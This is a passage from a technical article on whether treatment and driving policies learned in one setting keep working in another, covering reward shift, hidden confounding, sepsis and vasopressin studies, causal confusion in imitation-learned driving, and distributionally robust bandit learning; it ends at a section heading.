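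*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (Asiaee, Pal and Huling, 2026) derives a formula for the resulting error in an estimated treatment effect, assuming that U affects the outcome linearly. The error equals how strongly U changes the treatment effect, multiplied by how much the average of U differs between the two populations among people with the same record. If either quantity is zero, the trial result also holds in the other population.

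In the dosing example, the high dose beats the low one by 2U, so the first quantity is 2. Among patients with score x, U averages x/2 at hospital 1 and −x/2 where g = −1, a difference of −x. Multiplying 2 by −x gives −2x, so the high dose's average advantage changes from x at hospital 1 to −x where g = −1.

Asiaee and colleagues' formula is for the average effect over the whole target population. In this example, the errors for positive and negative scores cancel, so the average error is zero. A trial's overall result could therefore hold perfectly at another hospital while a personalised rule from the same trial did harm there.

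A second hospital may not help either. If it has g = 2, the rule achieves 0.714 there, better than at hospital 1, and an analyst could easily take this as good evidence that the rule works everywhere. The only warning sign is that patients with score x have an average U of 0.4x instead of 0.5x, which an analyst who looked only at the rule's performance would miss.

### Merging records from hospitals that disagree

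Now suppose that the data do include patients from a hospital with g = −1. They make up 20 per cent of the merged file, and the other 80 per cent come from hospitals with g = 1. Because the scores have the same distribution in both groups, the average of U among patients with score x in the merged file is

0.8 · (x/2) + 0.2 · (−x/2) = 0.3x

This is still positive when x is positive, so the learned rule does not change. The contrary data only reduce the estimated benefit of using the score. The rule's average value across the merged population is 0.8 × 0.564 − 0.2 × 0.564, or about 0.34, but its worst-case value over the two kinds of hospital is still −0.564.

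More records in the same proportions would not change this, and a test on a random part of the merged file would correctly give 0.34. An analyst who cares about the average patient would be right to use the score, since ignoring it has a value of 0, but ignoring it is better for an analyst who cares about the worst-off hospital.

The proportions may reflect which hospitals happened to share their data. If 80 per cent of the records had come from hospitals with g = −1, the analyst would have learned the opposite rule and harmed patients where g = 1. If each type of hospital had supplied half the records, the score would have appeared useless. Similarly, in the dyslexia meta-analysis, the marker that had opposite associations in the European and Asian samples showed no association in the pooled data.

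Keeping the hospitals' records separate would show that the two hospitals need opposite rules, but not which rule to use at a third hospital that had supplied no outcome data.

### Hidden causes of the treatment decision

Much of the research on hidden variables in policy learning deals with a different problem, in which U influences both the reward and the clinicians' choice of action, violating unconfoundedness. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient's race, which may affect access to treatment but is often missing from the records. Under such confounding, even unlimited data from one hospital do not determine a policy's value in that same hospital without further assumptions.

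In the dosing example, suppose that experienced doctors at hospital 1 can sense how fast a patient will clear the drug, although they never write it down. They give the high dose to every fast clearer and the low dose to every slow one, so the average recorded reward is 0.80 for both doses. An analyst who ignored the marker score and relied on these averages would expect a reward of 0.80 from giving everyone the high dose. The true value is 0, because half of the patients would receive the wrong dose.

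Liao and colleagues separate what analysts see in the records from what they need to know. They write do(a) for assigning action a to a patient, as opposed to observing that the patient received it. For hospital e, the two reward distributions are

- in the records: p_e(r | x, a) = ∫ p(r | x, a, u) · p_e(u | x, a) du
- under assignment: p_e(r | x, do(a)) = ∫ p(r | x, a, u) · p_e(u | x) du

The first averages over the hidden factor U among patients who received action a, while the second averages over it among all patients with the same record. If doctors act on U, these two groups differ.

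Randomisation at hospital 1 solves this problem because it makes p₁(u | x, a) equal to p₁(u | x). If a coin toss decided the dose, both dose groups would have the same mix of fast and slow clearers, and the analyst would correctly find that giving everyone the high dose is worth 0. But a policy for hospital 2 requires p₂(u | x), which may still differ from p₁(u | x) however doses are assigned at hospital 1. Randomisation at the original hospital therefore removes the effect of hidden variables that influence both action and reward, but not of those that influence both context and reward.

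In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) learned rules for hormone replacement therapy from observational data and checked them against a randomised experiment. They report that hidden confounding can lead existing methods to recommend harmful policies, and they propose a method that changes the current policy only where the evidence is strong. Some methods can correct for hidden confounding without an experiment, but they need additional assumptions or data.

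Saengkyongam and colleagues, who assume the logged action has no hidden causes, describe the two problems as complementary. Both can occur together in practice, as Liao and colleagues note for medicine, where populations differ and records omit clinical information that influenced treatment.

Suppose the doctors at hospital 1 act on U as before, and the analyst now uses the marker score. The learned rule is again to give the high dose when the score is positive. Its estimated value from the records is 0.86, which looks like an improvement on the doctors' average of 0.80. A randomised trial at hospital 1 would show that the rule is worth only 0.564, so adopting it would make patients worse off even there. The same rule is worth −0.564 at a hospital where g = −1, which the trial at hospital 1 would not show.

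## Do treatment policies learned in one hospital work in another?

The marker score that reverses its meaning between hospitals is an invented example. Researchers can test whether real policies fail in this way by learning a policy in hospital 1 and estimating its value, unchanged, in hospital 2. If that value is lower than that of hospital 2's own clinical decisions, adopting the policy would do harm. If it is lower than that of a policy learned from hospital 2's records, the locally learned policy would be better, although the transferred one may still improve on current practice.

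Most of the evidence concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The sepsis policies below all choose a treatment every hour or every few hours, so they are sequential and fall outside the contextual bandit model. A change of hospital can affect them in an additional way, because patients' conditions may develop differently between decisions.

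Sequential policies are harder to evaluate from records because a patient's importance weight is the product of the ratios for all the decisions. Suppose a new policy is 20 per cent more likely than the clinicians to choose the recorded dose at each of one patient's 18 decisions. That patient's weight is 1.2¹⁸, or about 27. If the policy is 20 per cent less likely to choose the recorded dose at each of a second patient's 18 decisions, that patient's weight is 0.8¹⁸, or about 0.018. The first patient counts about 1,500 times as much as the second, so a handful of patients can determine the estimate.

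### The AI Clinician

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy that chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. They learned it from about 17,000 admissions in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, and tested it without retraining on about 79,000 admissions to 128 US hospitals in a separate database. They estimated its value by weighted importance sampling, which divides the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. The estimate was higher for the policy than for the clinicians' decisions. Mortality in the second database was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

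The mortality comparison is weak evidence because clinicians tend to give the highest doses to the sickest patients. Patients whose dose was far above a moderate recommended dose would therefore die more often even if the recommendation were worthless.

Later work has mostly questioned whether the approach was sound in Boston, rather than whether it would work elsewhere. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, recount that critics in 2019 thought four-hour steps too coarse to capture rapid changes in a patient's condition. Another group found in 2021 that one-hour steps led to a significantly different policy. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on MIMIC-III, using two training methods. The ranking depended on the method, and policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall under one of them.

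In *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) report preliminary results in which knowing the treatment did not significantly help predict how the severity of sepsis would change. They suggest that the records may contain too little variety in treatments and outcomes, which could also explain why clinicians often find learned policies' recommendations spurious. If the effects of different doses are hard to distinguish in a hospital's records, a policy learned from them is uncertain even at that hospital. A good result at another hospital could then be due to imprecise evaluation as easily as to successful transfer.

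### A vasopressin rule in 227 other hospitals

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin for patients whose blood pressure falls dangerously low in sepsis. These patients first receive norepinephrine, which also raises blood pressure, and doctors disagree about when to add the second drug. The researchers learned an hour-by-hour rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and applied it unchanged to 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

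The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of these patients, whereas clinicians did so in 31 per cent. The rule's value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than that of the clinicians' decisions (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 52). The points come from a composite reward that combines survival with blood pressure, lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation), organ failure and norepinephrine dose. In a separate analysis, the odds of death in hospital were 19 per cent lower when clinicians acted as the rule recommended. The results were in the same direction in all three external databases.

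This is the best evidence that a learned treatment policy can keep its advantage over clinicians when it moves to new hospitals, but it concerns the average patient. One of the three databases, eICU, covers 208 of the 227 hospitals but contributed only 910 patients, about four per hospital, so the study could not have detected harm at any one of those hospitals. The study also compared the rule with existing practice rather than with rules learned at the new hospitals, so it does not measure the rule's regret there.

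The external data also cover the rule's recommendations poorly. The rule would have started more than half of the external patients on a drug that they never received. Even among patients for whom the rule and the clinicians both chose vasopressin, only 14 per cent received it in the hour that the rule recommended. The value estimate therefore depends heavily on the minority of patients whose treatment was similar to what the rule recommended.

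The mortality result also depended on how the researchers set up the problem. It lost statistical significance when they used two-hour time steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. When they discounted later rewards more heavily, the reduction in the odds of death shrank from 19 to 9 per cent, and the confidence interval included no effect. A 2020 review, *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, had warned that a badly specified reward could prevent a policy from producing meaningful treatment suggestions.

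Unrecorded variables could also account for the result. The records omit the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded variable could explain away the association if it changed both mortality and the likelihood of following the rule by a factor of about 1.46.

Randomised trials suggest a smaller benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 clinicians' guide to such studies, cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 for vasopressin and similar drugs, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. It calls for caution because the vasopressin study found a larger mortality benefit than the trials would suggest. It also says that patient selection and timing may matter, so a rule that optimises timing could do better than the average trial result.

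*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial now under way in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. The hospitals alternate between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches a low threshold (0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine or its equivalent per kilogram per minute) and when it reaches a high one (0.4). The learned rule started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, compared with 0.37 for clinicians. The trial can show whether earlier treatment saves lives, but it does not test the learned rule.

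### Retraining in Amsterdam and Beijing

Some studies described as external validation retrain part or all of the policy at the new hospital. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a large language model grade each patient's course of illness from the discharge summary. They learned a reward function from these grades and used it to learn a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors. Their data were 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III.

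The external test used 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, whose records lack several of the variables, including two measures of blood clotting. Tan and colleagues therefore trained another reward function, which scores patients' progress, on the variables that both databases share, and applied it in Amsterdam without adjustment. Because they then trained new policies on the Amsterdam patients, the experiment tests whether the reward function carries over from Boston, but not whether a dosing policy does.

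For each patient, Tan and colleagues measured how far the clinicians' doses differed from the recommended ones, and tested whether larger differences went with worse outcomes after adjusting for age, severity and other factors. They did not estimate the policies' values either. The associations were weaker in Amsterdam than in Boston, but the ranking of the reward functions was the same. Tan and colleagues caution that these are associations, not causal effects. The objection to the AI Clinician's mortality comparison applies here too, because adjusting for severity at the start does not account for patients who deteriorated later and therefore received higher doses.

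In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) moved one component unchanged. In their policy, a language model proposes doses similar to those clinicians would choose, and a separate value model picks the best of eight proposals. Rewards range from −1 for death to 1 for survival. On 500 MIMIC-III patients held out of training, the policy's estimated value exceeded the clinicians' by 0.214 (interval 0.091 to 0.300).

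At Peking University Third Hospital, Pei and colleagues kept the language model and refitted the value model on 571 local patients. The gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit or a small harm. The drop from 0.214 can't be attributed to the change of hospital alone, because much else differed. Mortality was 34 per cent in Beijing and 15 per cent in the Boston sample, and the Beijing policy chose only among five vasopressor levels, without fluids.

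The evaluation may also not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference. In Beijing, a policy of random doses had the same estimated value as the clinicians, 0.330, after the researchers constrained every alternative policy to overlap with recorded practice. In Boston, the main estimate for random dosing was −1.498, although no policy can do worse than −1. If the estimates do not distinguish clinicians from random dosing, they are weak evidence of whether a transferred component helps or harms.

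### The same hospital in a later period

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) trained two policies on MIMIC-III and tested them on MIMIC-IV without retraining. Both databases come from the same Boston hospital, so the test changes the period and the form of the records but not the hospital. The periods also overlap, since MIMIC-III runs from 2001 to 2012 and MIMIC-IV starts in 2008.

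Ren and Liao changed the measurements in patients' records to see how the recommended doses changed. In one scenario, only blood pressure fell. In the other, heart rate and lactate also rose, a sign that the patient was in greater danger and needed more support. On MIMIC-III, a policy trained to imitate clinicians responded almost identically in both scenarios. On MIMIC-IV, it recommended less vasopressor in the more dangerous scenario, while the other policy, which did not use past treatments as an input, continued to recommend more there.

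A dose response that reverses on newer records is worrying, but Ren and Liao did not estimate either policy's value on MIMIC-IV, and the reversal comes from a single training run. In another test, they added random errors to a kidney measurement that should not affect the dose. One run suggested that the imitating policy had become much more sensitive to these errors on MIMIC-IV, but averaged over five runs, its sensitivity hardly changed, from 0.060 to 0.062.

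The imitating policy was already flawed on the data it was learned from. As lactate rose, it reduced treatment by up to about 15 per cent, contrary to guidelines. Ren and Liao attribute this to patients being moved to comfort care, the kind of unrecorded decision that Liao, Ren and Yang warned about. Ren and Liao also cite a 2025 study by Nauka and colleagues that documented difficulties applying intensive-care sepsis policies in emergency care, a larger change of setting.

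### How different are the hospitals?

The vasopressin study allows a comparison of patients who all met the same definition of septic shock and were already receiving norepinephrine.

| | California (training data) | MIMIC-IV, Boston | eICU, across the US | Pittsburgh health system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 5 | 1 | 208 | 18 |
| Patients | 3,608 | 3,056 | 910 | 6,251 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at onset (µg/kg/min) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
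| On a ventilator at onset | 19% | 1% | 8% | 57% |
| Received vasopressin | 25% | 48% | 20% | 24% |
| Died in hospital | 44% | 38% | 28% | 43% |

Treatment varied widely, and patients in the eICU data were receiving about five times as much norepinephrine at the onset of shock as those in California. Clinicians in Pittsburgh typically added vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.6, compared with 0.14 in California. The databases probably record ventilation differently, because differences between patients are unlikely to explain ventilation rates as far apart as 1 and 57 per cent.

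Mortality ranged from 28 to 44 per cent even though the median organ failure score was 4 or 5 in every column. This is consistent with reward shift but does not establish it, because the score leaves out much of a patient's context and the patients received different treatments.

Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, compared the ten largest hospitals in the eICU database, using data from 24,179 patients. They fitted a probability model to one hospital's patients and calculated how much less probable another hospital's patients were under that model. The average gap in log-likelihood was 74.06 with one numerical encoding of the records and 50.77 with another. The hospitals clearly differ, but the size of the gap depends on the encoding and has no direct clinical meaning. Because the encodings combine diagnoses with medications, the gap also mixes context shift with differences in prescribing,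 and it does not measure how patients respond to treatment.

Hospitals also differ widely in end-of-life practice. Ren and Liao cite evidence that the share of intensive care deaths that follow withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranges from 0 to 84 per cent. If the records omit these decisions, the same reduction in dose may reflect recovery in one unit and the end of treatment in another.

### What failed predictions can and cannot show

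There is much more evidence about how prediction models perform across hospitals than about how treatment policies do. The best-known failure is the widely adopted Epic sepsis model. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, reports that an independent validation found the model missed two out of three patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33 per cent) and gave about seven false alerts for each correct one (a positive predictive value of 12 per cent).

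But prediction models can transfer well. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, in a community health system. They report strong performance with little variation across places and populations.

It is tempting to treat a drop in predictive accuracy as a measure of the harm that a treatment policy would do, but the two can come apart. A typical prediction model estimates a patient's outcome under the hospital's usual care. In the notation of the earlier sections, it estimates

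p_e(r | x) = Σₐ π_e(a | x) · p_e(r | x, a)

The model's prediction depends on the hospital's prescribing policy, π_e, as well as on how patients respond to treatment. If the hospital starts giving more patients an effective drug, fewer will die than the model predicts, even though each treatment works as before and the best policy is unchanged.

Changes in response can also make predictions wrong without changing the best decision. In the earlier example, better nursing raises recovery equally with and without the drug. Recovery predictions from a hospital without that nursing would be too low for every patient, but the policy would have no regret.

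The reverse can happen too. Suppose that two hospitals each treat half of the patients with a certain record, with these results:

| | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without treatment | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Hospital 2 | 30% | 20% | 25% |

A model from hospital 1 predicts a 25 per cent risk of death for a group of patients, which is exactly their current mortality at hospital 2. A policy from hospital 1 would treat all of them, raising their mortality at hospital 2 to 30 per cent. Treating none of them would reduce it to 20 per cent.

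Some common measures of accuracy also depend on the mix of patients. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. It tends to be lower at a hospital where patients have similar risks, even if every predicted risk is correct, because those patients are harder to rank. A model with a better AUROC may still be clinically inadequate if its probabilities are badly calibrated or it has no connection to a specific decision, according to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review.

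Failed predictions are still relevant because they often show that the relation between records and outcomes has changed. Reward shift is one possible cause. When an alert directly triggers treatment, as a sepsis alarm may, missing a case can also harm the patient. How much harm it does depends on what the clinicians would have done without the alarm.

### How much direct evidence is there?

None of these sepsis studies estimated that an unchanged policy had a lower value than the clinicians' treatment at a new hospital. The AI Clinician and the vasopressin rule both appeared to do better than the clinicians. The claim that learned treatment policies fail in new hospitals is therefore mostly inferred from differences between hospitals, from prediction models, and from how policies behave on altered records.

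The lack of recorded failures is only mildly reassuring, because the two favourable results are averages over many hospitals and come from observational records, in which a hidden variable could bias the estimates at both the old and the new hospitals. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends treating most outputs of such methods as hypotheses to test, partly because clinicians' unrecorded judgements influence treatment.

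Evidence on one-step decisions, which match the bandit model, is even scarcer. It includes the warfarin study and work on a stroke trial whose data researchers split by country.

The most informative comparison would evaluate an unchanged policy from elsewhere and a locally learned policy on the same new patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues moved a complete policy but trained no local alternative. Tan and colleagues trained policies in Amsterdam but did not evaluate the Boston policy alongside them. Pei and colleagues refitted the value model in Beijing before they tested anything. None of these studies therefore measured the regret of a transferred sepsis policy.

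## How does the same problem arise in autonomous driving?

Researchers can run an untested driving policy in a simulator, whereas they cannot let an untested policy treat patients. Driving studies have therefore compared a policy learned elsewhere with one learned locally, which the sepsis studies did not do. The terms of the bandit model apply to driving as follows.

| | Hospital | Driving |
|---|---|---|
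| Context, X | Age, laboratory values, history | Camera images, speed, route, nearby vehicles |
| Action, A | Drug or dose | Steering, braking, changing lane |
| Reward, R | Recovery | Progress without a collision |
| Environment, e | Hospital or period | City, country, weather, time of day, vehicle |
| Hidden variable, U | How fast a patient clears a drug | Road friction, other drivers' intentions |

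Road friction can cause reward shift just as the hidden clearance speed did in the dosing example. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 25 metres to brake to a stop on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, and about 98 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. Suppose a dark, shiny surface usually means water in one city and ice in another. A policy learned in the first city that brakes 30 metres before an obstacle stops in time there but crashes in the second, although the camera image and the action are the same.

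A policy must also infer other drivers' intentions from cues. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models in CARLA, a widely used simulator. In one familiar scenario, an emergency vehicle takes the right of way. When an ordinary car did the same, two models collided noticeably more often, apparently because they had learned that only emergency vehicles fail to give way.

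A new vehicle changes both context and action, because its cameras sit in different places and the same command may move it differently. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a paper on adapting published driving models to new vehicles, notes that improvements in test scores can reverse when the system that carries out the plan changes.

### The brake light and other misleading cues

Many driving policies learn by imitation, predicting what a human driver did in each recorded context without using any reward. Importance weighting could correct for clinicians' habits in the hospital analysis, but an imitation policy learns to reproduce the driver's habits, so it may act on any cue that predicts what the driver did.

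*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger with a thought experiment. Two identical networks learn to drive from video, but only one's video includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. That network learns to brake when the light is on, so it predicts the recorded actions well but drives badly. The other network learns to respond to pedestrians.

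Ordinary testing would miss this. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the recording has ten frames a second. The rule "brake if the light was on in the previous frame" is wrong only when braking starts and when it stops, which is 2 of every 600 frames, so it agrees with the driver 99.7 per cent of the time. But on the road, a car that follows this rule never starts braking, because the light never comes on.

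*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard ahead as a hidden common cause of the brake light and the braking. Like the marker score in the dosing example, the light predicts the right action without affecting which action is right. But the marker score became misleading in a different hospital, while the light does so as soon as the policy replaces the human driver, even in the same city.

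De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simple control tasks and three video games. They trained identical networks on the same expert demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action in the input. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than the networks that didn't see it, but played worse.

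De Haan and colleagues cite another team's driving results from a realistic video game. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation). De Haan and colleagues proposed trying out policies that use different subsets of the inputs and keeping the subset that works best. This remedy succeeded on most of their test tasks, but they did not try it on realistic driving.

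*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists related failures, such as policies that learn from the speedometer that a stopped car stays stopped. It reports that each has so far required either its own fix or repeatedly asking an expert what to do, which is expensive. Researchers disagree about whether to call the problem causal confusion or a shift in contexts caused by feedback. Both descriptions fit the brake light, which misleads the policy because the policy's own actions determine when the light is on.

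Misleading cues still affect recent systems. Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of routes, where both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic but one feature was changed in the second. The models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8 per cent on the changed routes. PlanT 2.0's score for avoiding roadworks fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign, although the simulator gave the model the exact position of every object. The changed routes were still drivable, since a rule-based driver lost only 1.8 per cent on them.

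PlanT 2.0 had all the relevant information, so this looks like a failure of coverage. If the training data always show cones beside a blocked lane, "change lane at cones" fits them as well as "change lane when the lane is blocked". But when the correct response to an unfamiliar object was to slow down or stop, as with an animal in place of a pedestrian, the average drop for the four strongest models was only 7.2 per cent.

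### When one decision changes the next

In the bandit model, a new treatment policy does not change which patients arrive. In driving, each action helps to determine the next context. If the car makes T decisions, the probability of a whole drive in environment e is

p_e(x₁) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | xₜ) · p_e(rₜ, xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ)

where the product runs over t = 1 to T. A new policy therefore changes the distribution of later contexts even if the city stays the same. A new city can also change the transitions, meaning how xₜ₊₁ follows from xₜ and aₜ. On ice, for example, the same steering command leaves the car in a different position. Liao and colleagues, who extend their own bandit analysis to sequential decisions, accordingly have to work out both the rewards and the transitions of the new setting.

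Small errors can then accumulate. Suppose a policy makes 100 decisions in ten seconds, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, the expected number would be 0.1. Now suppose that the first mistake takes the car into situations missing from the training data, where every later decision is also wrong. A first mistake at step t costs 101 − t wrong decisions, so the expected total is about

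0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) ≈ 5

Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure but roughly quadruples the second. The quadrupling is a worst case, because a car that drifts slightly can often recover.

Open-loop tests do not detect this problem, because the policy proposes a plan for each recorded situation but never carries it out. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives a simulated car and must continue from wherever its earlier actions have taken the car.

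*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared planning from recorded situations with closed-loop driving for turns at junctions. Four leading models planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns successfully from recorded situations. In closed loop, those four models and two others completed only 36 per cent on average, even under a more lenient rule. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 per cent of the same closed-loop turns.

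Small errors in direction caused many of the failures. For the three models tested this way, rotating the car 4 degrees towards its more vulnerable side at the junction entrance made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise completed. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect. Correcting the direction of the models' plans made about half of the failed turns succeed.

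Gao and colleagues then retrained a lane-keeping model, first on recorded drives and then with a method called DAgger, in which the policy drives and a teacher labels the right action in the situations the policy reaches. Its success rate on turns rose from 19 to 51 per cent after the first stage and to 76 per cent after the second. The rate also rose in two simulators not used for training, from 11 to 56 per cent and from 3 to 47 per cent. Training a policy on situations that its own mistakes lead to can therefore also help it in other environments.

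### Learning without action probabilities

Importance weighting requires the probability that the driver would take each action, which human driving logs rarely record. These probabilities would be hard to estimate because steering is continuous and drivers respond in similar ways to similar situations. Coverage is also poor. Drivers rarely make errors such as steering towards the kerb, so the logs contain few examples of how to recover from them.

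Even if the probabilities were known, the weights would be unusable. A nine-second drive at ten decisions a second involves 90 decisions. The 20 per cent difference per decision that gave a sepsis patient a weight of 27 would give this drive a weight of 1.2⁹⁰, or about 13 million.

This helps explain why developers rely on imitation and simulation instead. A simulator can show the result of any action, including those that human drivers avoid. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that earlier models trained by large-scale imitation failed every route in a CARLA test of long drives, and that reinforcement learning in simulation substantially improved performance. *DriveZero* (2026) replaces all human examples with drives by a policy in a simulator.

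But a simulator is itself an environment, and a policy may not work outside it. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, five models each had a "home" simulator that their developers had used for training or for reporting results. On average, these models completed 64 per cent of turns in their home simulators and 36 per cent in the other two.

### From Boston to Singapore

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate drivers in 3,200 nine-second scenes from Boston. They then tested it in closed loop on scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left. A drive counted as successful if the car reached its goal in time.

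| Policy | Success in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55% |
| Boston policy after simulated practice on Singapore's map | 87–94% |
| Recorded human actions, rounded to the simulator's steps | 88% |

The Boston policy did 13 points worse than one trained in the same way on the same number of Singapore scenes. But its regret is about 52 points if success is the reward, because the best policy succeeded 94 per cent of the time. That policy started as the Boston one and was trained further in a simulator where copies of itself drove the other cars. This training used Singapore's map, speed limits and traffic density, but no recorded drives from the city.

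The change of city alone can't explain most of the Boston policy's failures, because the policy trained in Singapore also failed 45 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute that policy's modest performance to the small amount of training data, and note that compounding errors dominate at that scale.

Road layout seems to have mattered more than traffic. The Boston policy left the road in 36 per cent of drives and had a collision in 4 per cent, and practice on the new map reduced both figures to below 1 per cent. But in the main test the learned policy controlled every moving vehicle, so it did not encounter the habits of real Singapore drivers. The simulator also supplied the positions of roads and vehicles, so the policy did not have to recognise them from camera images.

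Another experiment shows that an open-loop test can mislead in a new city. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, fine-tuned a planner on data from Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas and tested it in Singapore. In open loop, its average sideways deviation fell from 8.64 to 5.60 metres, an apparent improvement of 35 per cent. In closed loop, its overall score fell from 0.858 to 0.598. The open-loop measure is the greatest sideways distance from the line of the starting lane, so a car can score badly for making a necessary turn and well for hardly moving. One adaptation method in the study achieved low deviations while moving the car only 12 metres in eight seconds.

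Changes in lighting and surroundings can harm driving performance as much as a change of city. In closed-loop tests, *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) found that moving from rural to urban scenes, or from day to night, reduced accuracy by about 31 per cent on average. The effects were not additive. Making both changes together reduced accuracy by 29 per cent on average, but moving from day to night and from spring to summer reduced it by 81 per cent.

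Some policies still work in new places. *CORAL* (2026) trained a policy in one CARLA town, and it succeeded in 68 to 99 per cent of drives across eight towns. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three methods trained in another CARLA town had average success rates of 6 to 14 per cent in four unfamiliar towns. The tasks and systems differed, so these results don't show why one policy transferred better.

### What the bandit analysis still explains

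The bandit analysis still applies to each decision, as long as the reward includes the action's later consequences. An empty two-way street may look much the same in Boston and Singapore, but the correct lane is on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. If the context does not include which side people drive on, that side is a hidden variable that causes reward shift. In one test by Wang and colleagues, a car trained in Singapore drifted into the oncoming lane in Boston and hit another car head-on.

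If all the data came from Singapore, recording the driving side would not be enough, because it would be the same in every record and the policy could not learn what to do when it changed. With data from both cities and the driving side recorded, this difference would become a context shift, and merging the records could work.

The analysis also explains why more experience in the original city may not be enough. Wang and colleagues trained another copy of the Boston policy further in simulation, but on Boston's map instead of Singapore's. Its performance in Singapore improved somewhat, but its success rate levelled off well below that of the copy trained on Singapore's map.

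## Can a policy be made robust to every nearby distribution?

A hospital that adopts a policy from elsewhere often has no outcome data of its own, so nobody knows how its patients will respond. Distributionally robust learning addresses this uncertainty by choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value across all distributions within a chosen distance of the one that produced the data. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020) developed this approach for offline bandits in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*. One of their examples is a firm that has learned which products to recommend from its US customers and is about to enter Europe.

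They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P₀ is the distribution behind the data and P′ is another one, the divergence is

D(P′ ‖ P₀) = Σ P′(z) · ln( P′(z) / P₀(z) )

where z runs over all possible cases, each consisting of a context and the rewards under every action. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and its unit is the nat. All distributions with a divergence of at most δ form a ball of radius δ around the data.

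Such a ball contains infinitely many distributions, but a result from convex optimisation reduces the search for the worst one to a search over a single positive number, λ. The worst-case value of a policy is

V_δ(π) = max over λ of { −λ · ln E₀[exp(−R/λ)] − λδ }

where R is the reward under the policy and E₀ is the average over P₀. Importance weighting can estimate this average from logged records. The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each case by a factor proportional to exp(−R/λ), which makes bad outcomes more common.

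Suppose a policy succeeds with 80 per cent of patients and the radius is 0.1. The best λ is about 1.04. The average of exp(−R/λ) is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.382 = 0.506, and the formula gives 0.709 − 0.104 = 0.605. In the worst distribution, each failure has a weight of about 1.98 and each success a weight of about 0.76, so the success rate falls to 60.5 per cent.

| Radius | Worst case for an 80% success rate |
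|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.2% |
| 0.1 | 60.5% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% |
| 1 | 14.3% |
| 1.61 | 0% |

The last radius is ln 5, which is the divergence of certain failure from a 20 per cent chance of failure.

### What is allowed to change

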